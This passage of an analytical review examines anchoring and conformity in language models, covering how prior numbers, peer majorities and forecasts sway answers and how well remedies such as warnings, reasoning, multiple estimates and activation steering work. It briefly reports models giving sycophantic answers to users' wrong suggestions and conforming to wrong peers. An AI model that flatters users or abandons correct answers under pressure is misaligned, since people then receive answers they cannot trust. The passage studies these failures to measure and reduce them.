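With factual hints, GPT-3.5 was anchored more than the stronger models, moving furthest toward the hints on 28 of the 42 questions. Noise alone wouldn't produce this, because random shifts would go in both directions and leave the median near 0.

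A shift of a given size is also more likely to be statistically significant in a model whose answers vary little. On one question where the hints differed by 10, GPT-4's estimate moved by only 0.8, but its answers were so consistent that the p-value was below one in a billion. Lou and Sun's result therefore shows that anchoring is easier to detect in stronger models, and is weak evidence that they anchor more.

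The stronger models had no advantage when the second hint was someone's forecast. All three models adopted it almost completely. One question about the temperature in Ottawa first mentioned that it had been 68°F the previous Sunday, and GPT-4 answered 68 every time. When the prompt added a forecast of either 60°F from "Tom" or 76°F from "Sally", GPT-4's average answers for the two forecasts were almost 13 degrees apart. Its earlier answers were consistent only because it was repeating the first number in the prompt, so consistent answers are not necessarily a sign of knowledge.

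The eight questions with an unhelpful first hint support this. One asks how many upvotes a Reddit post will receive, and its first hint is the number of subscribers to the forum. Without a useful number to start from, GPT-4 and GPT-4o became erratic too. GPT-4 moved in the wrong direction on four of the eight questions, GPT-3.5 on five and GPT-4o on six.

### Accuracy predicts conformity better than size

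The broadest comparison of conformity is by Hussain and Nielbo, who tested 23 models from 19 families. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so the researchers measured size by *active parameters*, the number used for each token. The table shows how the conformity rate when four peers are wrong correlates with size and with the model's accuracy when it answers alone. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that conformity falls in a straight line as size or accuracy rises.

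| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with accuracy alone | −0.64 | −0.49 | −0.17 |
| Correlation with active parameters | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.18 |

None of the correlations between model size and conformity was statistically significant. Phi-4, the smallest model with 14 billion parameters, gave up 6.0% of its correct MMLU answers, while Apertus-70B, the largest, gave up 19.5%. More accurate models conformed less on the two multiple-choice tests.

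The correlation between accuracy and conformity is even stronger across subjects. It was −0.92 when Hussain and Nielbo averaged the 23 models' results for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Averaging over many models removes variation specific to each one, so this correlation should be stronger than the one for single models. Soffer and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 in an earlier comparison of the 57 subjects.

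Lucky guesses could explain part of this pattern, since they make up a larger share of a weak model's correct answers. But the correlation across models hardly changed (−0.62 on MMLU) when Hussain and Nielbo included only correct answers that the model had stuck to when one peer gave a wrong answer.

The result for size comes from a narrow range of models. They have between 14 and 70 billion parameters in total, and 14 of the 23 have between 24 and 36 billion. Hussain and Nielbo reply that active parameters cover a much wider range, from 2.4 to 70 billion. But a model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time can store far more knowledge than a model with 3 billion in total. The correlation with total parameters is also close to zero (about +0.04 on MMLU), but we can't infer from either correlation how a very small model would behave.

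Soffer and colleagues tested 12 models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters. The smallest size group conformed far more than the others, but most of this apparent effect of size comes from one of the group's two models, Llama-3.2-3B, whose rate of 40.8% was more than twice any other model's.

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between size and conformity was −0.47, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 in magnitude to be significant, so this result is inconclusive rather than evidence of no effect. When the models reasoned before answering, the correlation was significant, at −0.78.

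Soffer and colleagues argue that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the tasks. Their comparison between models can't establish this, because size and the share of tasks solved had a rank correlation of 0.95, which makes their effects almost impossible to separate. The share solved also significantly predicted conformity only when the models reasoned first. Comparing tasks within each model gives better evidence because it holds size constant. The models conformed more on the tasks that were hardest for the other 11.

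The text version of Asch's line test shows how this can make larger models seem more resistant. When they answered alone, models with up to 4 billion parameters matched the lines correctly 48% of the time, and those with at least 27 billion did so 96% of the time. The five models that followed the wrong majority more than 32% of the time all had 8 billion parameters or fewer. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the study, also exceeded 32%.

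Bellina and colleagues similarly found that larger models conformed less on easy images but remained vulnerable on images near the limit of what they could distinguish. A larger model may therefore be able to distinguish harder images without being any more independent on images near its own limit.

They also state that small and large models conform to a similar extent, which seems to conflict with this. The two statements are compatible if they compare models at the same distance from their limits, but the study doesn't test that directly. Its main statistical analysis rescales each model's conformity and difficulty to that model's own range, which removes the differences between models needed to test the effect of size.

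The strongest evidence for an effect of size comes from comparisons within model families. In Weng and colleagues' BenchForm, the smallest model in each family abandoned more of its correct answers than the largest did when six peers answered wrongly. Qwen2-7B, for example, abandoned 95.1% of them and Qwen2-72B 28.9%. Larger models were usually more accurate too, but Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B both answered 62.4% of the questions correctly on their own, and the smaller one still abandoned 60.9% of its correct answers, compared with 39.7% for the larger. Overall accuracy can't explain that difference, though this is only one pair.

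### Choices with no right answer

More capable models can also be more likely to follow a majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested this by giving groups of copies of the same model a choice with no right answer. Each copy started with one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z", and the group began evenly split. At each step, one copy saw a list of the others' opinions, but not its own, and chose which to support.

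The chance of choosing an opinion depended on how many others held it. For nearly all the models, it closely followed the formula

chance of choosing k = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (share for k − share for z))]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β is the *majority force*. If β is 0, the model chooses at random. Suppose 60% of the others support k. With a β of 1, the model chooses k about 60% of the time, much as if it had copied one member at random. With a β of 3, it chooses k about 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow.

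In groups of 50, copies of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while copies of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B, whose ability is between that of the two pairs, moved toward agreement but didn't reach it in the time allowed.

The majority force usually weakened as groups grew, so De Marzo and colleagues estimated the largest group in which each model could still agree within a reasonable time. In theory, agreeing that quickly requires β to be at least half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 members and 3.5 for 1,000. The limit was about 30 for Llama 3 70B and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. Models with higher MMLU scores generally had higher limits. GPT-4o was an exception, with a limit of about 80 even though it is newer than GPT-4 Turbo.

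More capable models generally followed the majority more in this experiment. This doesn't mean they are more likely to abandon what they know, because the choice had no correct answer. A low β also measures randomness rather than independence. GPT-3.5 failed to agree with its copies largely because its choices were erratic, just as its erratic answers made it look less anchored in Lou and Sun's experiment. De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences between models on simple counting tasks, so the weaker models' difficulty wasn't simply in counting opinions.

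Even a slight reason to prefer one option can weaken the majority's influence. When De Marzo and colleagues named the opinions "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes" and did not always join a unanimous group. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up with 100 pairs of real positions on subjects such as environmental policy, in which each model's choices depended on both the majority and its own leaning. A simulated group of 50 could still settle for a long time on the position its members leaned against if an early majority happened to form around it.

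### Size, knowledge, certainty and training

What a model knows explains the conformity results better than its size does. Knowledge explains why the same model can keep its answers in one subject and give them up in another, which size can't. It also fits De Marzo and colleagues' results, because we would expect a model without an answer of its own to conform.

Knowing more does less to help a model resist when it can't check the answer. On SimpleQA, a model's accuracy barely predicted its conformity. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that knowing many facts doesn't help a model verify any particular one. The models gave up 77.5% of their correct answers when the answer was a number and 59.8% when it was a person's name. However, all the models scored poorly on SimpleQA, so their accuracy varied little, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

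More accurate models were also less likely to accept correct answers from their peers. On MMLU, accuracy correlated at +0.67 with keeping a correct answer when the group was wrong, but at −0.42 with switching from a wrong answer to a right one. Part of their resistance may therefore be a general tendency to keep their answers. Alternatively, the few questions a strong model gets wrong may tend to be those where it has learned a false answer that it gives with high confidence.

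Certainty could explain both results, since a model that is sure of its answer should be hard to move whether or not it is right. Owusu and Feldman found that certainty predicted resistance to anchors, and that adding accuracy did not significantly improve the prediction. If larger models tend to be more certain, this might also explain the difference between the two Gemma2 models. But none of these size comparisons measured certainty well enough to test this. The Ottawa question shows that the steadiness of GPT-4's answers is a poor measure of its certainty.

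Training probably matters too, because models of similar size can behave very differently. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up 1.8% of its correct answers, while Seed-OSS-36B gave up 58.5%. A developer's newer models sometimes resist much better than its older ones without being larger. Mixtral-8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, gave up 59.0%, while the later Mistral-Small-3.2, with 24 billion, gave up 16.1%. These models differ in knowledge and design as well as training, so we can't tell which difference explains the results.

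A cleaner test would be to train models of several sizes on the same data and in the same way, then compare how far they move toward an anchor or a wrong majority, using only questions that they all answer correctly and with equal certainty. If the larger models still moved less, size would have an effect of its own. The test should also include a separate set of questions that the models get wrong, paired with correct hints or correct answers from peers, to check whether the larger models judge evidence better or are just harder to move.

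## Attempts to reduce anchoring

Most attempts to reduce anchoring change the prompt, for example by telling the model to ignore the anchor. Others let the model reason at greater length, combine several estimates or alter the model itself. A remedy can also change the model's answers when there is no anchor, so a fair test applies it both with and without the anchor, or with a high and a low one, and checks whether the gap between the answers shrinks.

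### Instructions to ignore the anchor or think again

Lou and Sun tried four instructions on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using the 12 questions where the anchor was a named person's forecast. One instruction told the model that the hint contained an expert's answer and that it should ignore it. The others asked the model to reason step by step, to write down general principles before reasoning, or to reflect on its reasoning and correct it. The published shifts give these median indices:

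| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Ignore the forecast | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Chain of thought | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Principles first | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reflection | 0.94 | 0.86 |

None of the instructions made much difference, and with only 12 questions, the small changes could easily be due to chance. Calling the forecaster an expert may have made the forecast more persuasive, but the instruction made it fairly clear which number to disregard, and both models still followed that number.

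Huang and colleagues used their SynAnchors questions to test a wider set of remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of questions that still counted as anchored. The two-step questions have relevant anchors, and the one-step questions have irrelevant ones.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B, two-step | Llama, one-step | Llama, all | Qwen2.5-7B, two-step | Qwen, one-step | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
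| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| "Think cautiously" | 38.3% | 34.3% | 36.8% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge | 43.3% | 62.2% | 50.5% | 38.3% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Second attempt | 36.7% | 41.0% | 38.4% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 48.0% |
| Own criteria first | 19.0% | 33.3% | 24.7% | 34.5% | 50.0% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.3% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
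| Contrastive decoding, low layers | 36.7% | 38.9% | 37.5% | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Contrastive decoding, high layers | 38.3% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 38.0% |

Asking the models to think cautiously didn't help. The prompt also told them to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, so they had little room to think. A second method, which asked the model to rethink its answer and give a more accurate one, made Qwen worse. Its first answer was still in the conversation and may have acted as another anchor.

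The background knowledge was a relevant fact that didn't reveal the answer. For a question about how much plastic packaging UK homes throw away, it was the number of households (27.8 million). With this information, Llama's overall rate rose from 34.7% to 50.5%, and nearly all of the increase came from the one-step questions.

All four prompt-based remedies raised the one-step rate in both models. This may not mean that the irrelevant numbers became more influential, because the test counts any large enough change in the answer, in either direction. For example, a household count can lead a model to attempt a calculation, and a small model that has to answer at once may get a different result each time. If the comparison answers came from prompts without the remedy, the test would also count changes caused by the remedy itself.

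The two-step test is a better measure here because it compares a high anchor with a low one. On that test, the most successful remedy was a two-phase prompt. The model first reasoned for up to 128 tokens, setting out its own criteria for the answer and how it would assess the quantity without a reference value, and then gave a final answer. Anchored questions fell from 23 of 60 to 11 of 58 for Llama and from 26 of 60 to 20 of 58 for Qwen. Qwen's overall rate didn't improve, because its one-step rate rose from 35% to 50%.

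Written reasoning may have helped in this case, but not in Lou and Sun's experiment, because the models here had more relevant knowledge to reason from. A model can estimate the world's avocado water use from other things it knows, but it knows much less that would help it predict next Sunday's temperature in Ottawa.

### Warning negotiators and judges

Warning a model about the anchor sometimes reduces its effect. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had two copies of the same model haggle over 161 items from online classified adverts, with 322 negotiations per condition. In one condition, the researchers instructed the seller to open with a price above its target. In another, they also told the buyer about this tactic. The scores below measure the final price, where 1 is the seller's target and 0 is a minimum price used only for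 scoring.

| Model | No tactic | Seller opens high | Buyer warned | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 49% |

The warning lowered the price for all four models, but it never removed more than half of the increase caused by a high opening offer. For GPT-4o, a high opening offer raised the price by about 26% of the gap between the two sides' targets without the warning, and by about 22% with it.

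Some of the rise may come from bargaining rather than anchoring. A seller who opens higher can make the usual concessions and still finish with a higher price, even if the buyer's view of what the item is worth hasn't changed. A warning about anchoring would do little to prevent that.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning on GPT-4.1 as a judge, which had marked texts down when the prompt included a random prior score below the pass mark. The warning told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes, which were there only for tracking. Another version of the prompt required a chain of thought, with a separate assessment of each criterion before the score. The results for one summary were:

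| Prompt | Score, no history | Score, with prior score | Change | Effect of one extra point in the prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.267 |
| Chain of thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Neither remedy reduced the drop in score with history. Chain of thought seems to have made the drop much larger, because the score without history rose while the score with history stayed almost the same.

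The warning stopped the new score from following the value of the prior one, which is the part of the effect that most clearly counts as anchoring. The remaining drop may be a reaction to the earlier failure itself. This is only suggestive, because the test used one text and one model.

The warning did better on the 441 business messages. Adding together the messages that the older model had classified wrongly and rightly gives the number that GPT-4.1 classified correctly:

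| Prompt | No earlier label | Wrong earlier label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Chain of thought | 231 | 187 | 44 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | 16 |

A wrong earlier label reduced GPT-4.1's correct answers by 16 with the warning, compared with 40 without it. The chain of thought made the model more accurate overall but no more resistant to the label. It also used 17.7% more tokens than the standard prompt in the summary test, while the warning used 6.2% more.

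These totals come from an unusually harsh test, because every label in the second column was wrong. About half of the older model's labels were right, however, so a judge that ignored them all would lose any help from the correct ones.

### Longer reasoning

Comparisons between models, such as those on SynAnchors, suggest that reasoning reduces anchoring. Takenami and colleagues also gave the buyer's role to two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, while keeping the seller the same, and found that a high opening price affected them less than it did other buyers. But reasoning models differ from the others in their training and sometimes in size, so these comparisons don't show that the reasoning itself reduced anchoring.

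Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tried to vary only the amount of reasoning. The experiment used seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families and 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Five of the scenarios were about anchoring. Four of the models were reasoning models, with limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens. Each model answered on a 7-point or 11-point scale, ten times per condition.

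The limits turned out to be a poor way to control how long the models reasoned:

| Model | Average tokens, limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens each model actually used, and found that anchoring did not reliably weaken as models used more. The anchors moved answers in the expected direction in all seven models, by an average of 16% of the scale, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale. Across all six biases, the reasoning models were no less biased than the most closely related non-reasoning models.

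This is fairly weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help. Three of the four models reasoned for about the same length whatever limit was set, and five anchoring scenarios are too few to detect a modest benefit. Such a benefit remains possible, since the smallest anchoring effect (11% of the scale) was in the reasoning version of Qwen3 and the largest (20%) was in the non-reasoning Claude.

The effect of reasoning may also depend on the kind of question. On a factual question, a model can use other facts to form its own estimate and rely less on the anchor. A management scenario gives it less to calculate. If this is right, reasoning should do little to reduce anchoring when the anchor is the only information available. Bose found this with gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model, which adopted the anchors for invented commodities almost completely.

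Kraishan also tested a one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by an average of 1.5% of the scale, about a tenth of the anchoring effect. The reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), and two of the seven models didn't improve.

Huang and colleagues, however, found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the model was not anchored. They suggest that other information dilutes the anchor's influence. But the model may rely on the anchor when it has little other information about the subject, in which case mentioning the anchor would be a symptom of anchoring and not a cause.

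### Anchors on both sides

Another approach is to give the model both a low and a high anchor. Lou and Sun showed GPT-4 a low and a high forecast together. On eight of the 12 questions, the model's answer without a forecast lay between the two, and its average answer with both forecasts was close to its answer without one. For the temperature in Ottawa, it answered 68°F with no forecast and an average of 68.5°F with both. With one forecast at a time and a chain of thought, its averages were 60.9°F and 75.7°F.

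On the other four questions, both forecasts pulled the answer in the same direction, and showing them together didn't help. On one of these questions, GPT-4 answered 6 without a forecast, an average of 9.0 with one forecast and 11.7 with the other, and 10.0 with both.

Lou and Sun recommend collecting hints from many angles so that no single one dominates. However, they compared the answers with GPT-4's answers without the forecasts, which aren't necessarily correct. In the Ottawa question, 68°F was just the previous Sunday's temperature. It was also exactly halfway between the two forecasts, so GPT-4 may have averaged them or repeated the earlier temperature.

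The weighted-average description of anchoring shows when balancing works. If w is the weight on the anchor and is the same for both anchors, the average of a high-anchored and a low-anchored answer is

average = (1 − w) × own value + w × midpoint of the two anchors

Suppose the true value is 300, the model would also have said 300 without an anchor, and w is 0.4:

| Anchors | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
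| 200 and 400 | 260 and 340 | 300 |
| 200 and 800 | 260 and 500 | 380 |
| 400 and 800 | 340 and 500 | 420 |

The average is right only when the anchors are equally far from the truth on opposite sides. In the second row, the truth lies between the anchors, but the average is still wrong. If the model's own value is wrong too, the average is right only if the two errors happen to cancel.

This makes averaging hard to use as a remedy, because anyone who could place two anchors evenly around the truth would already know the answer. Two anchors could be placed evenly around the model's own unanchored estimate, but averaging the answers then only recovers that estimate, which a single prompt without an anchor would have provided. Collecting several real forecasts is still worthwhile if the forecasters know something about the question, because their forecasts add evidence, but this benefit disappears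 if they all make the same mistake.

Whether two anchors are evenly placed around a value also depends on the kind of average used. Dividing and multiplying 300 by 1.5 gives anchors of 200 and 450. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 300, but their arithmetic mean is 325. If a model gave each anchor as its answer, the arithmetic mean of its answers would be about 8% too high.

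### Asking for several estimates at once

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one later and averaging the two. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tests a similar method, in which a model gives five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it is. The final estimate is their weighted average.

With random numbers as anchors, this change reduced the anchoring index for Qwen3-8B from 0.946 to 0.338. The model's estimates had been more than twice as high under the high anchor as under the low one, and were now about 32% higher. For gpt-oss-120b, the index rose from 0.039 to 0.197, and the difference between estimates grew from about 3% to about 17%. Jhang reports both results as descriptive, without a significance test. The planned test of the same change in Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose index was already small, found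 no significant difference.

Asking Qwen3-8B for five estimates must have changed the estimates themselves, because averaging alone can't explain its improvement. Averaging cancels random errors, but the anchor is in the prompt for all five estimates, and if it shifts them all equally, it shifts their average by the same amount. Perhaps a model that would otherwise repeat the anchor has to produce other values when asked for five. The same requirement could lead a model that already has a good answer to add worse ones, some of them closer to the anchor.

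Asking for several estimates can also make a model less accurate. In later experiments on probability problems, Jhang found that asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

A small pilot changed the response scale instead. GPT-4o-mini gave five estimates for each of four problems about mixed groups, with irrelevant high and low anchors. Its answers under the two anchors differed by 3.27 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 and by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 13. Four problems are too few to show that an unusual scale weakens anchoring.

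### Changing the model

Fine-tuning (training a model further on selected examples) had little effect in Huang and colleagues' experiment. They trained a small set of added parameters on conversations that showed no anchoring. The two-step rates did not change in either model. On the one-step questions, Qwen's rate fell from 35.0% to 27.5%, or from 14 questions to 11. These totals reuse the old results for questions in the training set, so they understate any improvement on the rest. Even so, a drop of three questions is not much evidence of a benefit.

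They also tried *contrastive decoding*, which picks each token by comparing the final layer's prediction with an earlier layer's and favouring tokens that gained probability between the two. This should help if anchors act mainly in the early layers, as their activation patching seemed to show. The average index on two-step questions fell slightly, from 0.394 to about 0.37 for Llama and from 0.463 to between 0.39 and 0.42 for Qwen. But the share of anchored questions hardly changed, and Llama's one-step rate rose from 29.0% to 38.9%.

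A different group, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to remove bias directly from a model's activations. Their method, *activation steering*, has two steps. They first collected activations from pairs of prompts, where one encouraged the model to trust a mental shortcut and the other encouraged it to question the shortcut. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction, v. While the model answered new questions, they then subtracted a multiple of this direction from its activations:

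new activations = old activations − strength × v

In experiments on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, steering reduced the share of biased answers by about 28%. This figure covers anchoring and three other judgement biases combined, including the tendency to stick with a failing project because of money already spent. Llama's average score on 25 tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point, but Qwen's fell by 19 points.

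The control experiments make this result much less impressive. Subtracting random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Directions learned from other families of bias worked about as well as the matching ones. Much of the reduction may therefore come from disrupting the model generally, which would also explain Qwen's loss of ability. The researchers also picked the best of 93 combinations of layer and strength using 100 samples per family, so the reduction would probably be smaller on new questions.

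The study provides little evidence that steering can reduce anchoring in particular, because it doesn't give a separate figure for anchoring and the prompts used to find the judgement direction were about relying on similar past situations, not about numbers in the prompt. Prompts that asked the models to avoid judgement biases did no better, and lowered accuracy by 4.4%.

### Withholding the earlier judgement

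Leaving a number out of the prompt prevents it from anchoring the model. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe omitting irrelevant history as the direct safeguard for LLM judges. This requires no extra reasoning or access to the model's internals, and it shortens the prompt.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, show why telling a model to ignore information is a poor substitute for leaving it out of the prompt. They studied the effects of race, gender and users' opinions, not numerical anchors. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers compared each answer with the one the model gave when the prompt didn't mention race or gender. The table shows the average distance between the two answers, measured in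 the log-odds of answering yes.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Told to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Asked what it would decide if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Shown a redacted version as well, and told to use only that | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The instructions reduced some of the systematic differences between groups, but every instruction moved the answers further from those the model gave without the information. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' summary test, the warning similarly raised the judge's score from 4.245 to 4.500 even when there was no history to disregard.

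Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves, which couldn't see the original conversation. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. The models didn't always remove everything they should have from these messages. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but about a third of its messages revealed the gender through a pronoun. It is safer for the person or program that builds the prompt to remove this information.

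One way to reduce anchoring is to ask for the estimate in a new conversation that doesn't contain the earlier number. This is easy when the number has its own field, like a judge's prior score, but harder when it appears in passing in a user's question or a long document, because someone has to notice it and decide whether it is relevant.

Withholding an earlier judgement from the model also loses any useful information it contains. The user can keep that information by getting the model's estimate without the earlier judgement and then combining the two outside the model, giving more weight to whichever source has been more accurate in the past. The user then controls how much the earlier judgement counts, though it may still count for a lot.

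## Attempts to reduce conformity, and what they cost

Keeping earlier judgements out of the prompt reduces anchoring, but it is a poor remedy for conformity, because developers usually let models see each other's answers so that one can catch another's mistakes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to show a model its peers' answers while making it less likely to follow a wrong majority. The early tests concentrated on wrong majorities, so they gave little evidence of whether a remedy also makes a model ignore peers who are right.

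### Four changes to the prompt

Zhu and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, *Devil's Advocate*, adds a peer who gives a different wrong answer from the majority's. It draws on research on human committees, where appointing someone to disagree can make the others think more independently. The method reduced conformity on opinion questions and, mainly in Llama-3 and Gemma2, on factual questions.

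Devil's Advocate had a similar effect on sycophancy. In this test, instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Adding a second wrong answer to the user's message cut the model's sycophantic answers from 25.2% to 12.4% and raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 87.6%. The added answer gives no hint of the right one, so it probably helped by contradicting the first, which showed that at least one of the two must be wrong.

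*Question Distillation* replaces the list of peers' answers with a one-line summary, such as "All participants before you have chosen B". Zhu and colleagues had found that Llama-3's attention concentrated on the repeated answer in the prompt. The summary substantially reduced conformity even though it gives the model the same information as the list, which suggests that repetition has some influence of its own. But *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* found that a single statement without a speaker misled models more often than six identical ones, so the effect of repetition may depend on the rest of the prompt.

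Weng and colleagues tested two other remedies on Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B. *Empowered Persona* replaces the usual description of the model as a helpful assistant with one that encourages it to think independently. One measure of its effect was the *independence rate*, the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps under both Trust and Doubt. This rate rose by 11.4 points to 40.0% for Llama3-70B, and by 11 points to 68.6% for Qwen2-72B.

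With the new persona, both models' conformity rates fell in all four tests with peers. One of these tests is Correct Guidance, where all six peers are right and the rate is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects. The lower rate in that test means the persona made both models worse at learning from their peers.

*Reflection* adds a message asking the model to double-check its answer. With Llama3-70B, the conformity rate fell from 44.4% to 22.8% under Trust and from 69.9% to 35.2% under Doubt. The independence rate reportedly rose from 28.6% to 68.5%, but this can't be right if all the figures cover the same answers. A model that loses 35.2% of its correct answers under Doubt can keep at most 64.8% of them under both Trust and Doubt.

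Reflection lowered Qwen2-72B's conformity rate under Doubt and Wrong Guidance but raised it from 30.5% to 45.0% under Trust, because the model often switched from its own answer to the majority's when it reconsidered. It also corrected fewer of its mistakes under Correct Guidance.

### Resistance and Receptivity

Measuring both effects requires two numbers, which Hussain and Nielbo call Resistance and Receptivity. *Resistance* is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps when its peers are unanimously wrong. *Receptivity* is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are unanimously right.

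Results for two models in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) show why a conformity rate isn't enough to judge a model. With six unanimous peers, Gemma-2-9B kept 81.6% of its correct answers but corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B kept 4.5% and corrected 98.2%. Which model looks much better depends on whether the peers are always right or always wrong.

Hussain and Nielbo tested the four published remedies and two of their own on 23 open-weight models, with four scripted peers who were either all wrong or all right, apart from the dissenter in Devil's Advocate. They adapted the published methods to fit a single prompt:

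- **Devil's Advocate:** one of the four peers gives a different wrong answer.
- **Question Distillation:** the prompt tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the peers framed their answers. The full list of answers stays in the prompt, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' version.
- **Empowered Persona:** the prompt describes the model as a confident, independent expert.
- **Reflection:** the prompt asks the model to reconsider the question on its merits before answering.
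- **Anchored Reconsideration** (new): the model should decide on the merits and change its answer only for a specific reason.
- **Reasoning first** (new): the model works through the question step by step before answering, using up to 2,048 tokens.

The first row of the table gives the rates with no remedy, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Method | MMLU Resistance | MMLU Receptivity | GPQA Resistance | GPQA Receptivity | SimpleQA Resistance | SimpleQA Receptivity |
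|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 74.9% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 70.0% | 17.8% | 94.3% |
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
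| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Every method that required an immediate answer lowered Receptivity, and the methods that raised Resistance the most generally lowered Receptivity the most. On MMLU, Reflection raised Resistance by 7.9 points and lowered Receptivity by 15.3. Devil's Advocate had no clear effect on Resistance.

If we plot Resistance against Receptivity, the five immediate-answer methods and the prompt with no remedy fall close to one downward line on each test (R² between 0.80 and 0.90). On MMLU, Receptivity falls by about two points for each point of Resistance gained. The trade-off also appears within individual models, with a negative slope for 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and for all of them on the other two tests.

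Hussain and Nielbo explain this trade-off by noting that wrong and right peers make their claims in the same words, so an instruction can change how much weight the model gives its peers but can't help it tell which peers are right. Suppose a model switches whenever its confidence in its own answer is below 80%, and an instruction to be independent lowers that threshold to 70%. The model now keeps every answer it holds with 70% to 80% confidence, including the wrong ones. Anchored Reconsideration was meant to avoid this by asking for a specific reason to switch, but it had the same kind of drawback as the other attempts.

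The line is approximate. By my calculation, Question Distillation is about 2 points of Resistance above it on MMLU, and reasoning first is 3.3 points above. Each method was tested with a single wording, so these results don't rule out a better one.

The experiment may also have put Reflection and Anchored Reconsideration at a disadvantage. The instructions were to reconsider the question or not to change an earlier answer, but the prompt didn't include the model's earlier answer. The trade-off could be different in a longer conversation.

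Qu and colleagues tested Reflection on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using 2,500 questions. Each model answered alone, answered again after seeing six peers' answers, and then had a chance to reconsider. When the peers were wrong, Reflection cut the share of correct first answers that became wrong from 63.9% to 41.2%. When the peers were right, it cut the share of wrong first answers that were corrected from 52.7% to 33.4%. Both rates fell by slightly more than a third, so Reflection blocked good and bad changes about equally. The models often just went back to their first answer.

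Another limitation of both studies is that the scripted peers state an answer without a real argument for it. Live peers would usually give reasons, and a model might be able to tell wrong peers from right ones by finding mistakes in their reasoning. But a persuasive bad argument could also mislead the model more than an unsupported answer would.

### When a remedy is worth its cost

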